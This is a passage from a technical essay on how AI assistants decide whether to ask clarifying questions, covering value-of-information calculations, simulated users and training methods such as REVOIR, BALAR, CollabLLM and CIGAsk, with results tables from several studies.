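An assistant that misunderstands how users behave will draw the wrong conclusions from what they do. Pragmatic reasoning is especially exposed to this because it assumes that users choose their moves to inform. In the block example, with a probability of 0.2 for X, the assistant completes the wrong shape this often:

| | User builds as if alone | User chooses moves to inform |
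|---|---|---|
| Assistant assumes the user builds as if alone | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic assistant | 40% | 0% |

The pragmatic assistant does worse with a user who wants Y and puts a block beside the stack without thinking about how it looks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic reasoning makes the assistant more responsive to the user whether or not its model is accurate. That is true in the sense that a user who learns the convention can always get either shape, but it won't help someone who uses the assistant only once.

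Better data on users is a more direct remedy. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several simulated users with real people, who completed 25% of a house in three minutes. Simulated users trained only to maximize reward completed about 80% and predicted people's next actions poorly. Those trained only to imitate people predicted them well but completed only about 9%. Simulated users that combined imitation with planning completed 26% and predicted people nearly as well as the imitation-only ones. The recordings used to build these models came from five people, who may not represent users in general.

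The assistant can also treat the user's habits as unknown. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) proposes an assistant that gives advice while maintaining a joint belief about what the user wants and which biases affect their choices. Fern and colleagues start by assuming that users are close to rational, then revise that assumption as they observe a particular person.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues describe an assistant that tries to increase the user's *empowerment*, roughly the range of outcomes the user can bring about, instead of guessing the user's goal. In one example, a robot faces four closed doors and wrongly infers that the person wants door B. An assistant guided by empowerment would open B and C, but not A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C. This approach works well when helping means giving the user more options.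 Deleting files removes options, so the assistant still has to find out which files the user wants deleted.

### Users who are still finding out what they want

Assistance games usually assume that users know what they want. Lawrence Chan, in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, calls this assumption "very weird", since people often can't tell whether they will like an unfamiliar food until they try it. If an assistant asks such a user what they want, the user can only guess.

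*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) analyses a user who learns from experience. Suppose the user suggests a restaurant each week, the assistant books the one the user has suggested most often so far, and only the user finds out how good it was. If the user knows their own tastes and only occasionally suggests the wrong place, the total loss stays finite however long this continues. If the user is still learning and always suggests the best place so far, the two may settle on a mediocre restaurant forever because neither tries the alternative.

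The assistant can prevent this by booking every restaurant occasionally, but less often as time goes on. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss then goes to zero if the user suggests the restaurant with the best record to date more often than any other.

They also found that a worse learner can be easier to help. For example, a user might suggest the same restaurant after a good dinner and a different one after a bad dinner. Alone, this user would never settle on the best place. But the assistant can infer from each suggestion whether the last dinner was good, so it can choose as well as if it had observed the result of each dinner directly.

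Chan now thinks that assistance games had little influence because they were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, developers had mostly adopted a cruder method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that would rate highly. AssistanceZero weakens the objection about scale, at least for a game with clear rules and a known way to score the result. A user's request in ordinary language has neither, so to decide whether a question is worth asking, an assistant must estimate the possible intents, the likely answers and the payoffs itself.

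## Computing the value of a question with a language model

A language model can supply rough versions of these estimates, and ordinary code can do the arithmetic. Before each turn, the agent goes through these steps:

1. List the intents that the request might fit.
2. Give each intent a probability.
3. Draft several questions.
4. For each question, simulate the replies of users with different intents.
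5. Work out what the agent would believe after each reply.
6. Find the best action under each of those beliefs, average the payoffs, and subtract the payoff of the best action now.
7. Subtract the question cost.
8. Ask the question with the highest result if that result is above zero. Otherwise, act.

After a real reply, the agent revises its belief and starts again. An error at any step can change the decision.

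### Listing and weighting the intents

An agent can't allow for an intent it hasn't listed. Suppose one in five users who ask the server agent to delete "the old backups" mean a third set of files, and the agent knows of only two. It thinks the older set is right with probability 0.7, but the true probability is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. It calculates an expected payoff of 1 for permanently deleting that set, but the true expected payoff is 0.56 × 10 + 0.44 × (−20) = −3.2. The usual sign of a missing intent is a reply from the user that fits none of the listed ones.

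Dong and colleagues avoid this problem in their guessing games by giving the model a complete list of 100 animals or 15 diseases. REVOIR, a method developed by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has the model write up to five readings of the request, then drop unlikely ones and add others as the conversation goes on. It also prompts the model to merge two readings if the same answer would satisfy both, since the agent only needs to distinguish intents that call for different actions.

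*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) splits the intent into separate features, such as whether a patient's headaches are acute, chronic or episodic. It adds a feature when the remaining questions seem unlikely to make it certain enough in the turns left. Without this step, accuracy on a set of medical cases fell from 67.9% to 58.6%.

Designers get the probabilities in several ways. Dong and colleagues ask the model to state them as numbers. In REVOIR, the model scores how well each reading fits the conversation from 0 to 10, and code divides each score by the total. BALAR has the model label each possibility as likely, neutral or unlikely, then converts the labels into fixed weights.

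Scores can understate how much the agent has learned. On REVOIR's scale, 5 means the conversation neither supports nor contradicts a reading. If one of five readings scores 10 and the others score 5, the first reading's probability is only 10/30, or 33%, however clearly the user has confirmed it.

An agent's probabilities are *well calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it states a probability of 70%. An overconfident agent, like the server agent that was wrongly 98% sure, asks too few questions, and an underconfident one asks too many. Dong and colleagues compared the stated probability of the model's top guess with how often that guess was right. Calibration was reasonable for animals and worse for diseases.

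If no probabilities can be trusted, the agent can plan for the worst case. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) treats the hidden item as the choice of an opponent who wants the questioning to last as long as possible. Suppose there are three possible items and three questions, each of which singles out one item. Asking in a fixed order can take two questions, but choosing the first question at random takes 5/3 questions on average, whichever item the opponent chose. The agent must identify the item with certainty, so the method doesn't give an assistant a way to decide when a guess is good enough.

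### Simulating the conversation

Questions with a few fixed answers limit the number of simulated replies. Dong and colleagues have the model draft five yes-or-no questions at a time in their guessing games.

Drafting several candidate questions also helps avoid useless ones. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied a cooperative version of Battleship in which a "captain" shoots at hidden ships and can ask yes-or-no questions of a "spotter" who sees the whole board. When Llama 4 Scout, a small model from Meta, played captain by itself, 18.5% of its questions could reveal nothing new. When code chose the most informative of several drafts, the share fell to 0.2%.

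To simulate replies, the model can play a user with each intent in turn, or mark every animal on the list "yes", "no" or "maybe" in one pass. Echarghaoui and colleagues warn that a model asked for too many of these judgements in one call tends to give each reply nearly the same probability whatever the intent, which makes every question look worthless. They therefore use a separate call for each combination of question and feature.

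Grand and colleagues avoid these judgements by having the model translate each question into a short computer program. They run the program on a sample of possible boards and count how often the answer is yes, allowing for a 10% chance that the spotter's reply is wrong. This works because code can generate possible boards. Nobody has a comparable generator for what users might want, so an assistant has to rely on the model's judgement. A designer can at least record the predicted replies and check how often real users give replies to which the model assigned a low probability.

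The designer can update the agent's belief with Bayes' rule, or add the simulated reply to the conversation and ask the model for new probabilities. The second method is simpler, but it can make a useless question look valuable. Suppose the server agent considers asking for the server's name. The model gives the older set a probability of 0.8 after one simulated reply and 0.9 after another, and the two replies are equally likely. These probabilities average 0.85, but the agent's current belief is 0.7. For a reversible deletion, the expected payoff appears to rise from 8.8 to 9.4, so the question seems to be worth 0.6 even though it reveals nothing.

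A designer can catch this error by checking whether the beliefs after each reply, weighted by the probabilities of the replies, average to the present belief, as they should. Passing this check doesn't prove the beliefs are right, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Scoring the actions and subtracting the cost

The agent then needs a payoff for each action under each intent. In a guessing game, the designer can set these payoffs in advance. For open-ended answers, REVOIR has the model score a draft answer against each reading of the question, without access to the correct answer. A draft that addresses the right reading but gets the facts wrong can therefore score well.

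The agent also has to think of the right action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected loss from considering too few actions. In the simplest case, each sampled action has a probability of at most δ of not being the best one, and payoffs span a range of D. With K independent samples, the expected loss is then at most Dδᴷ. For the permanent deletion, D is 30. If δ is 0.3, the limit falls from 9 with one sample to 0.07 with five.

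Dong and colleagues subtract the same amount for every question in the final step. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR applies no penalty for words up to a budget set by the user, then a penalty that rises to 1 at twice the budget. BALAR has no penalty for asking questions and stops when its certainty is high enough or it runs out of turns.

### Results at different question costs

Dong and colleagues tested the procedure in four settings with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

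- **Animals:** The agent identifies one of 100 animals and earns 1 for a correct guess.
- **Diagnosis:** It identifies one of 15 conditions, using records of real conversations between doctors and patients, and earns 10 for a correct guess.
- **Flights:** It sees five of a user's past choices and predicts which of three new flights the user would prefer.
- **Shopping:** It buys a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers have removed details, such as size or colour, from the request.

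They compared the procedure with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. Each cell in the table below gives the score of the value-of-information method, then that of the best alternative, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. The guessing scores combine animals and diagnosis. They match the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, which would make the maximum 20.

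| | GPT-4.1, question cost 0.01 | GPT-4.1, question cost 0.05 | Gemini, question cost 0.01 | Gemini, question cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing games | 14.14 / 14.40 | 9.07 / 8.30 | 7.38 / 5.96 | 4.05 / 3.79 |
| Flights | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| Shopping | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

The method did better than every alternative in seven of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in three. This is a demanding standard because the best alternative differs between comparisons, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

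Two examples show the advantage over a fixed threshold. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, an agent with a 90% threshold asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, while the value-of-information agent asked 8 and made the same correct guess. In a diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after 9 questions with the wrong answer. The value-of-information agent kept asking because more was at stake, and found the right answer after 13.

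The earlier finding that the best threshold depends on the question cost comes from a test of Gemini on the guessing games. Dong and colleagues compared their own method with the alternatives at five costs:

| Question cost | Value of information | Best alternative | Which alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Threshold of 90% |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Threshold of 90% |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always five questions |
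| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Threshold of 50% |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never ask |

The method wins at the three lower costs but loses at the two higher ones, and at 0.20 it does worse than an agent that never asks. The two sets of results for Gemini differ at the costs they share (8.64 and 7.38 at 0.01), so small margins in either table mean little.

### Why the agent asks too much when questions are expensive

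Looking only one question ahead can't explain the loss at 0.20, because that shortcut can make an agent stop asking too early but never too late. Unless the loss is due to chance, it must come from overestimating the value of the questions.

The animal games contain evidence of such overestimates. In the earlier example of this game, one question was worth 0.01. Both models guessed right about 1% of the time without asking, so if their beliefs were well calibrated, their first question was also worth about 0.01, or at most 0.02 if the agent allowed for the answer "maybe". When each question cost 0.05, the agent should have guessed immediately and earned 0.01 per game.

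Instead, the agent running on GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions on average, guessed right 74% of the time and earned 0.74 − 0.57 = 0.17. Here the inflated estimates made up for the short-sighted rule by leading the agent to ask useful questions that the exact calculation would have rejected. When Dong and colleagues raised the cost of a question from 0.01 to 0.05, the number of questions per animal game fell only from 11.8 to 11.5 with GPT-4.1, but from 8.5 to 4.2 with Gemini.

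At higher costs, the same inflation may do more harm than good. That is a conjecture, as are the two possible sources of inflation that follow.

One problem is poor calibration. The value of a question depends on what the agent would believe after each possible reply, and checking its current top guess doesn't test those beliefs. Small errors matter a lot when the stakes are high. In the diagnosis task, overestimating the improvement in accuracy by five percentage points adds 0.5 to a question's apparent value, enough to make a useless question seem worth its cost of 0.20.

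The other is choosing the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose five questions are each worth 0.05, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will average about 0.11. At a question cost of 0.10, the agent would ask 58% of the time, although every question is worth only half its cost. If it drew five new questions on the next turn, it could make the same mistake again. At a cost of 0.01, these errors would do little harm because all five questions are worth asking.

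A designer could correct for the second problem by using one set of simulations to choose a question and a new set to estimate its value. This wouldn't help if the model consistently overestimates how much it will learn. In that case, the agent could subtract a safety margin from every estimate, as in the rule for advice-seeking agents described earlier. Comparing predicted and actual gains over many conversations would show how large the margin needs to be.

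The result at 0.10 is harder to interpret because the rival threshold was picked as the best of nine settings after the scores were known, so some of its lead may be luck.

### Comparing a question with a correction

The procedure so far assumes that the conversation ends when the agent acts. REVOIR can also allow for a user who corrects a wrong answer. Write R(b) for the expected payoff of acting under belief b, c for the question cost, k for the cost of a correction and m for the chance of one. In simplified form, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare

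V_act = R(b) + m × (expected payoff after the correction − k)

V_ask = expected value of V_act after the reply − c

The agent asks if V_ask is higher. It estimates m as one minus the probability of the most likely reading.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and two readings have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Either a reply or a correction tells the agent which reading is right. Asking is then worth 1 − c, and acting on the likelier reading is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − k) = 1 − 0.3k. The agent should therefore ask if c is less than 0.3k, which is the earlier rule for tasks where the user can correct a mistake.

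Replacing REVOIR's payoff with the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the true intent produces a method based on information gain, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call REIGN. The expected payoff is then minus the entropy of the agent's belief, so without costs or corrections, the benefit of asking equals the expected fall in entropy. Because the two methods are otherwise identical, comparing them tests whether it matters that REVOIR's payoff depends on the task.

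### Results on ambiguous questions

The comparison used CondAmbigQA, a collection of factual questions with several readings. For instance, the answer to "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" depends on which version the user has in mind. One language model, GPT-4o-mini, both played the user and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version of the test the first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it up to five times.

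These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with REVOIR and REIGN on their smallest word budgets. ReAct is a common method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The entropy-threshold method uses the same kind of belief as REVOIR but asks questions until its uncertainty falls below a set level.

| | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
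|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REIGN | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| Model told the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

The scores differ little, so REVOIR's main advantage with this model is asking fewer questions. It matched ReAct with about half as many questions and corrections, but when the answer was final it used four times as many tokens. With its largest word budget, REVOIR scored 0.553 and asked 5.6 questions, while REIGN scored 0.536 and asked 9.1. With information gain, the agent kept asking after the answers had stopped improving the result.

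REVOIR's lead in accuracy was clearer with two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini. When the answer was final, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct. REIGN and the entropy threshold came close, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR did.

When users could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked fewer questions in advance. The number fell from 1.9 to 1.0 with the smallest budget and from 5.6 to 2.6 with the largest. The user's total burden, questions plus corrections, fell with the larger budgets but rose slightly with the smallest, from 1.9 to 2.2. REIGN hardly changed with the largest budget, still asking 8.5 questions and also receiving 1.7 corrections.

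Giving an ordinary agent more time to think didn't have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its scores improved only slightly and inconsistently. They suggest the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the question as asked, without considering whether to clarify it. They saw similar patterns with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

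Gemini dealt with ambiguity differently, by covering several readings in one answer. Asked about Santa, it named five actors from different film and television versions. With reasoning switched on, its immediate answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise long answers that covered several readings. Users may want such answers to factual questions, but an agent that deletes files can't act on every reading, because it could delete files the user wanted to keep.

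### Results on household preferences

The second test, ADAPT, takes place in a simulated kitchen described in text. An agent prepares breakfast for a user with preferences it can't see, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. These are the results for users who were new to the agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B:

| | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
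| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Agent told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 13 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions. For users the fine-tuned model had trained on, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences and the fine-tuned model 44.1%. But there REVOIR's examples included the tested user's own preferences, so 56.0% is a better estimate of how it would do with a new user.

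Much of the improvement came from how the agent represented its belief. Without examples, it satisfied between 33% and 36% of preferences when it weighed six complete user profiles against each other, and between 49% and 52% when it kept a separate probability for each preference. Someone who wants oat milk may or may not want drinks served first, and six profiles can cover only a few such combinations.

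REVOIR may have stopped asking too soon. Each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1, yet the agent asked roughly two questions and scored well below the agent that knew the preferences. It might have missed the value of questions that are useful only in combination, or underestimated what single answers would add. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

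In this test, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask at any time. This put REVOIR at a disadvantage, and it means the results don't cover questions that arise during the work, such as what to do with a wormy apple. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list both the one-step lookahead and the separation of questions from actions as limits of the method.

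### How realistic the simulated users are

REVOIR's belief about a user comes from one language model, and another language model plays the user. Communication may be easier between two models than between a model and a person. To make the test harder, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated user dismiss one clarifying question in five with replies like "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR did not account for. REVOIR still had the highest score with both Llama models when the answer was final.

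They also had nine people at their university read finished conversations from the question-answering test. The readers agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But they were more lenient, and agreed in only 8 of the 18 cases where the simulated user was dissatisfied. No real user has yet answered REVOIR's questions, but given this leniency, real users might correct the assistant less often than the experiment suggests, either because they need less or because they don't notice some mistakes. When readers preferred one of two final answers, the automatic score matched their preference in 41 of 57 cases.

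### Letting code handle the probabilities

The Battleship study shows what a model gains when code tracks the belief. Grand and colleagues recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had language models play captain on the same boards, with up to 15 questions and 40 shots per game. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 if the captain hits every part of every ship and never misses.

They added three aids one after another. The first used code to choose the most informative of the model's draft questions, the second to choose the shot most likely to hit, and the third to decide whether to ask or shoot. The third compared the best shot's current chance of hitting with 0.95 times the expected chance after a question. The captain asked only if the answer was expected to raise the chance of a hit by a relative 5% or so, for example from 0.40 to above 0.42. The discount acts as a penalty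 on asking. Without it, any question that might improve the next shot would seem worth asking.

| | F1 score alone | F1 score with all three aids |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | Not tested |

With all three aids, Llama 4 Scout beat the human players in 82% of comparisons on the same board, up from 8% without them. It also beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

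Choosing the most informative draft question raised the F1 scores of the two weaker models by less than 0.03 on its own, because the models made poor use of the answers when they picked their own shots. An assistant may likewise gain little from choosing good questions if it doesn't properly update its beliefs on the answers before acting.

The third aid, the comparison between asking and shooting, also changed when the captain asked questions. Without help, Llama 4 Scout tended to use up its 15 questions at the start. People and GPT-5 asked about eight in total and saved some for later, when they knew more about where the ships might be. With the third aid, the weaker models also spread their questions out.

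BALAR divides the work in a similar way for tasks where nobody can write a program that generates the possibilities. The language model proposes the features and labels, and code does the Bayesian updates and picks the question with the highest information gain. Echarghaoui and colleagues tested it on detective cases, puzzles and medical cases, with at most 25 questions. With Qwen2.5 32B, BALAR scored 14.6% higher than the best rival method on the detective cases, 38.5% higher on the puzzles and 30.5% higher on the medical cases. Its score on the medical cases was 73.6%, compared with 83.6% for a model given all the patient's information.

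Those scores use the settings that worked best for BALAR on the same cases. When the researchers chose the settings on half the cases and tested them on the other half, BALAR was still ahead in four of six comparisons across two models. In a separate test on the medical cases with ten questions, choosing by information gain reached 67.9%, letting the language model choose reached 61.4%, and choosing at random reached 52.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the evidence for an advantage over random choice is much stronger than the evidence for an advantage over the model's own choice.

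Information gain suits these tasks better than it suits most of an assistant's work, because their goal is to find one correct answer and there is no penalty for asking questions up to the limit.

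## Training a model to ask when it pays

To calculate the value of asking a question, an agent has to call a language model many times before each turn. A developer can instead train the model in advance to decide whether to ask, but the most common kind of training may teach it not to ask.

### Why ordinary training can discourage questions

In *preference training*, people or another language model compare replies to the same message, and the assistant learns to write the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge each reply without seeing what follows, so a question gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible. When the task is to permanently delete the old backups, guessing has an expected payoff of 1, while asking first brings 8.5, which is 10 minus 1.5 for the question. A rater who looks only at the first reply sees a payoff of 1 from the guess and a loss of 1.5 from the question.

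In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) describe this as a mismatch between two objectives. Preference training maximises the expected usefulness of a single reply, while the user wants the whole conversation to be useful. Raters also have to guess what the user meant, and they may guess wrong. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 real chatbot requests and found that more than 23% lacked a fact essential to a good answer. GPT-4 usually answered even these directly.

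Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for the cause in the training data. In UltraFeedback, a collection of machine-generated preferences, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. As they trained a small model on this data, it agreed less and less with people about when to ask a clarifying question. But it didn't clearly ask fewer of them. The model asked clarifying questions in 0.5% of its turns before training and 0.9% after, a difference within the margin of error. People asked them in 3.1% of theirs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preference training worsens the timing of clarifying questions than that it makes them rarer.

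### Judging a reply by what follows

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) scores an assistant's first reply after letting the conversation continue. Several simulated users send the same ambiguous question, each with a different answer in mind. If the assistant asks a clarifying question, each user replies and the assistant then answers. The first reply's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected.

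They tested this on 1,960 factual questions with three small models. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, which are higher when the assistant gives more of the expected answers and fewer wrong ones:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer immediately | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, trained on the outcome after the user's reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
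| Choose whether to ask, trained on the same outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The second and third rows differ only in how the researchers ranked questions during training, so looking one exchange further ahead improved the questions. The models in the last row asked a question about 60% of the time. If a question and a direct answer satisfied equally many simulated users, training favoured the direct answer. This amounts to a penalty for asking that is just above zero, because satisfying one more user was always enough to justify a question.

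With Llama 2, decisions about when to ask matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from asking just as often but at random. But ambiguity is the wrong standard if the model would still answer incorrectly after the user explained. The model was better at recognising clear questions that it would answer correctly without asking, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% at random.

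Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. They simulate several turns after each reply and score the whole conversation as

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + rating for engagement

The second term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and a language model supplies the rating. In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. One reply guessed at the details and got them wrong, while another asked about them. A language model rated the guess as more helpful. On the task score alone, both replies got zero, since a question contains no program. When the simulation ran for two or three more turns, the question scored much higher.

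In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained one. Prompting the untrained model to ask questions made the sessions longer, because it often asked unnecessary ones. The scoring has two weaknesses. The engagement rating can reward questions that don't help with the task, and the text penalty stops increasing once it reaches 1, even if the model keeps asking questions.

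### Putting the question cost in the reward

More recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out conversations and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. The simplest reward is a score for the final action minus a fixed amount for each question. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) give a shopping assistant 1 for identifying the object a user means, −1 for naming the wrong one, and −0.1 for each question. By the earlier formula, the break-even confidence is 1 − 0.1/2 = 95%.

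A model can learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward. A popular method called GRPO runs several conversations from the same request and reinforces everything the model wrote in those that scored above average. A useful question and a redundant one in the same successful conversation therefore get equal credit. Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared GRPO with imitating an ideal questioner and with their own method, BACE. In BACE, a fixed model drafts a question and an answer, and training changes only a small component that chooses between them.

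| Stopped at the right time with the right answer | Tasks that need two questions | Tasks that need three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 86% | 48% |
| GRPO | 66% | 25% |
| BACE | 85% | 56% |

The last column covers only 48 tasks, so BACE's lead over imitation there is about four tasks. Imitation also treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer as equally bad departures from the example, so the model's decisions don't depend on the question cost.

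More than 99% of BACE's choices followed the rule of asking while more than one object remained possible. This rule makes sense because, with two objects left, a question that identifies the right one is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, ten times the penalty for asking. With such a large gap, the task barely tests whether a model can learn to skip a question that isn't worth asking.

Some developers reward behaviour instead of results. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, deduct 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that misses every missing fact. A question earns 0.8 if it covers some of the missing facts and 1 if it covers all of them. Such a reward is easy to calculate, but it would be the same for a permanent deletion as for a reversible one. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) describes a reward that gives extra points for helpful questions and short conversations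 only if the final answer is correct.

### A model that takes the cost as an input

A model trained with one question cost may behave badly at another. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, include the costs in the prompt and vary them during training. Their reward for a conversation is

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

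Accuracy, scored from 0 to 100, measures how closely the answer's words match those of the correct answer. The assistant can answer on its best guess, list answers for several readings, or ask one question and then do either. In training, α was 0, 2 or 20, and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5.

The training loop has five steps:

1. Simulate many conversations for each request, with different intents and cost weights.
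2. Discard those with very inaccurate answers and those in which the simulated user ignored the assistant.
3. For each request and pair of weights, find the course of action with the highest average reward across the intents.
4. Train the assistant on the best conversation for each intent that followed this course of action.
5. Repeat with the updated assistant, for three rounds in total.

The averaging in step 3 keeps the assistant from learning to imitate lucky guesses. On ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a factual question set, the average reward after one round was 2.0 with averaging and −11.5 without it.

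The table shows average rewards after all three rounds for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The questions in PACIFIC are about financial reports that only the assistant can see. The last row shows the reward the trained model could have received by choosing the best course of action in hindsight.

| | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
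| Untrained, told the costs and asked to reason | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Untrained, always answers | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Untrained, always asks one question | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Trained | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

Some of the improvement comes from better direct answers rather than better decisions about asking. On clear AmbigQA questions, a model trained only to give better direct answers earned 31.0, almost as much as the fully trained one.

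Training did make the model respond to the costs. These are the shares of AmbigQA conversations in which each model asked a question:

| | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told the costs | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, told the costs | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as questions became more expensive. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, but it adjusted less than the trained model did. Both Gemini models are from 2025, so current ones may respond better.

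Berant and colleagues also tested the model with cost weights not used in training. The model asked fewer questions as α rose and listed fewer alternatives as β rose, and its rates were between those for the nearest training weights. This is good evidence that the model can adjust to costs between those used in training, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a cost far outside that range.

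A model's average rate of asking can also move in the right direction while many of its individual decisions are wrong. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best, the model switched correctly in 45% of AmbigQA cases and 62% of PACIFIC cases. About half of the switches it made on AmbigQA were wrong. A designer who checks only whether a model asks less as the penalty for asking rises would miss these errors.

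### Crediting a question for its answer

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address the problem of shared credit with a method called CIGAsk. After the simulated user replies to a question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct final answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once without it. The credit for the question is

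ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the credit is ln 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk limits this credit to the range −0.5 to 2, multiplies it by 0.3, and assigns it to the question instead of spreading it over the conversation.

A model that never asks questions can't learn to ask from this credit. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus. The final answer also earns a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the correct answer.

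The main test used PACIFIC, with GPT-4o as the simulated user and Qwen2.5 7B as the assistant:

| | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| ReAct | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without either addition | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
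| CIGAsk without the credit for replies | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The bonus mainly changed how often the model asked, and the credit for replies made its questions more useful. A model retrained with the same method for each task scored 0.724 on questions about passages of text, compared with 0.638 for imitation. On open factual questions, it found the exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 11%.

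CIGAsk still asked too often. Only about 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the conversations in which it asked a question began with a clear request. With Gemma 2 9B as the assistant, it asked a question for only 3% of clear requests and 81% of ambiguous ones, and scored 0.774. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between the models could be due to chance.

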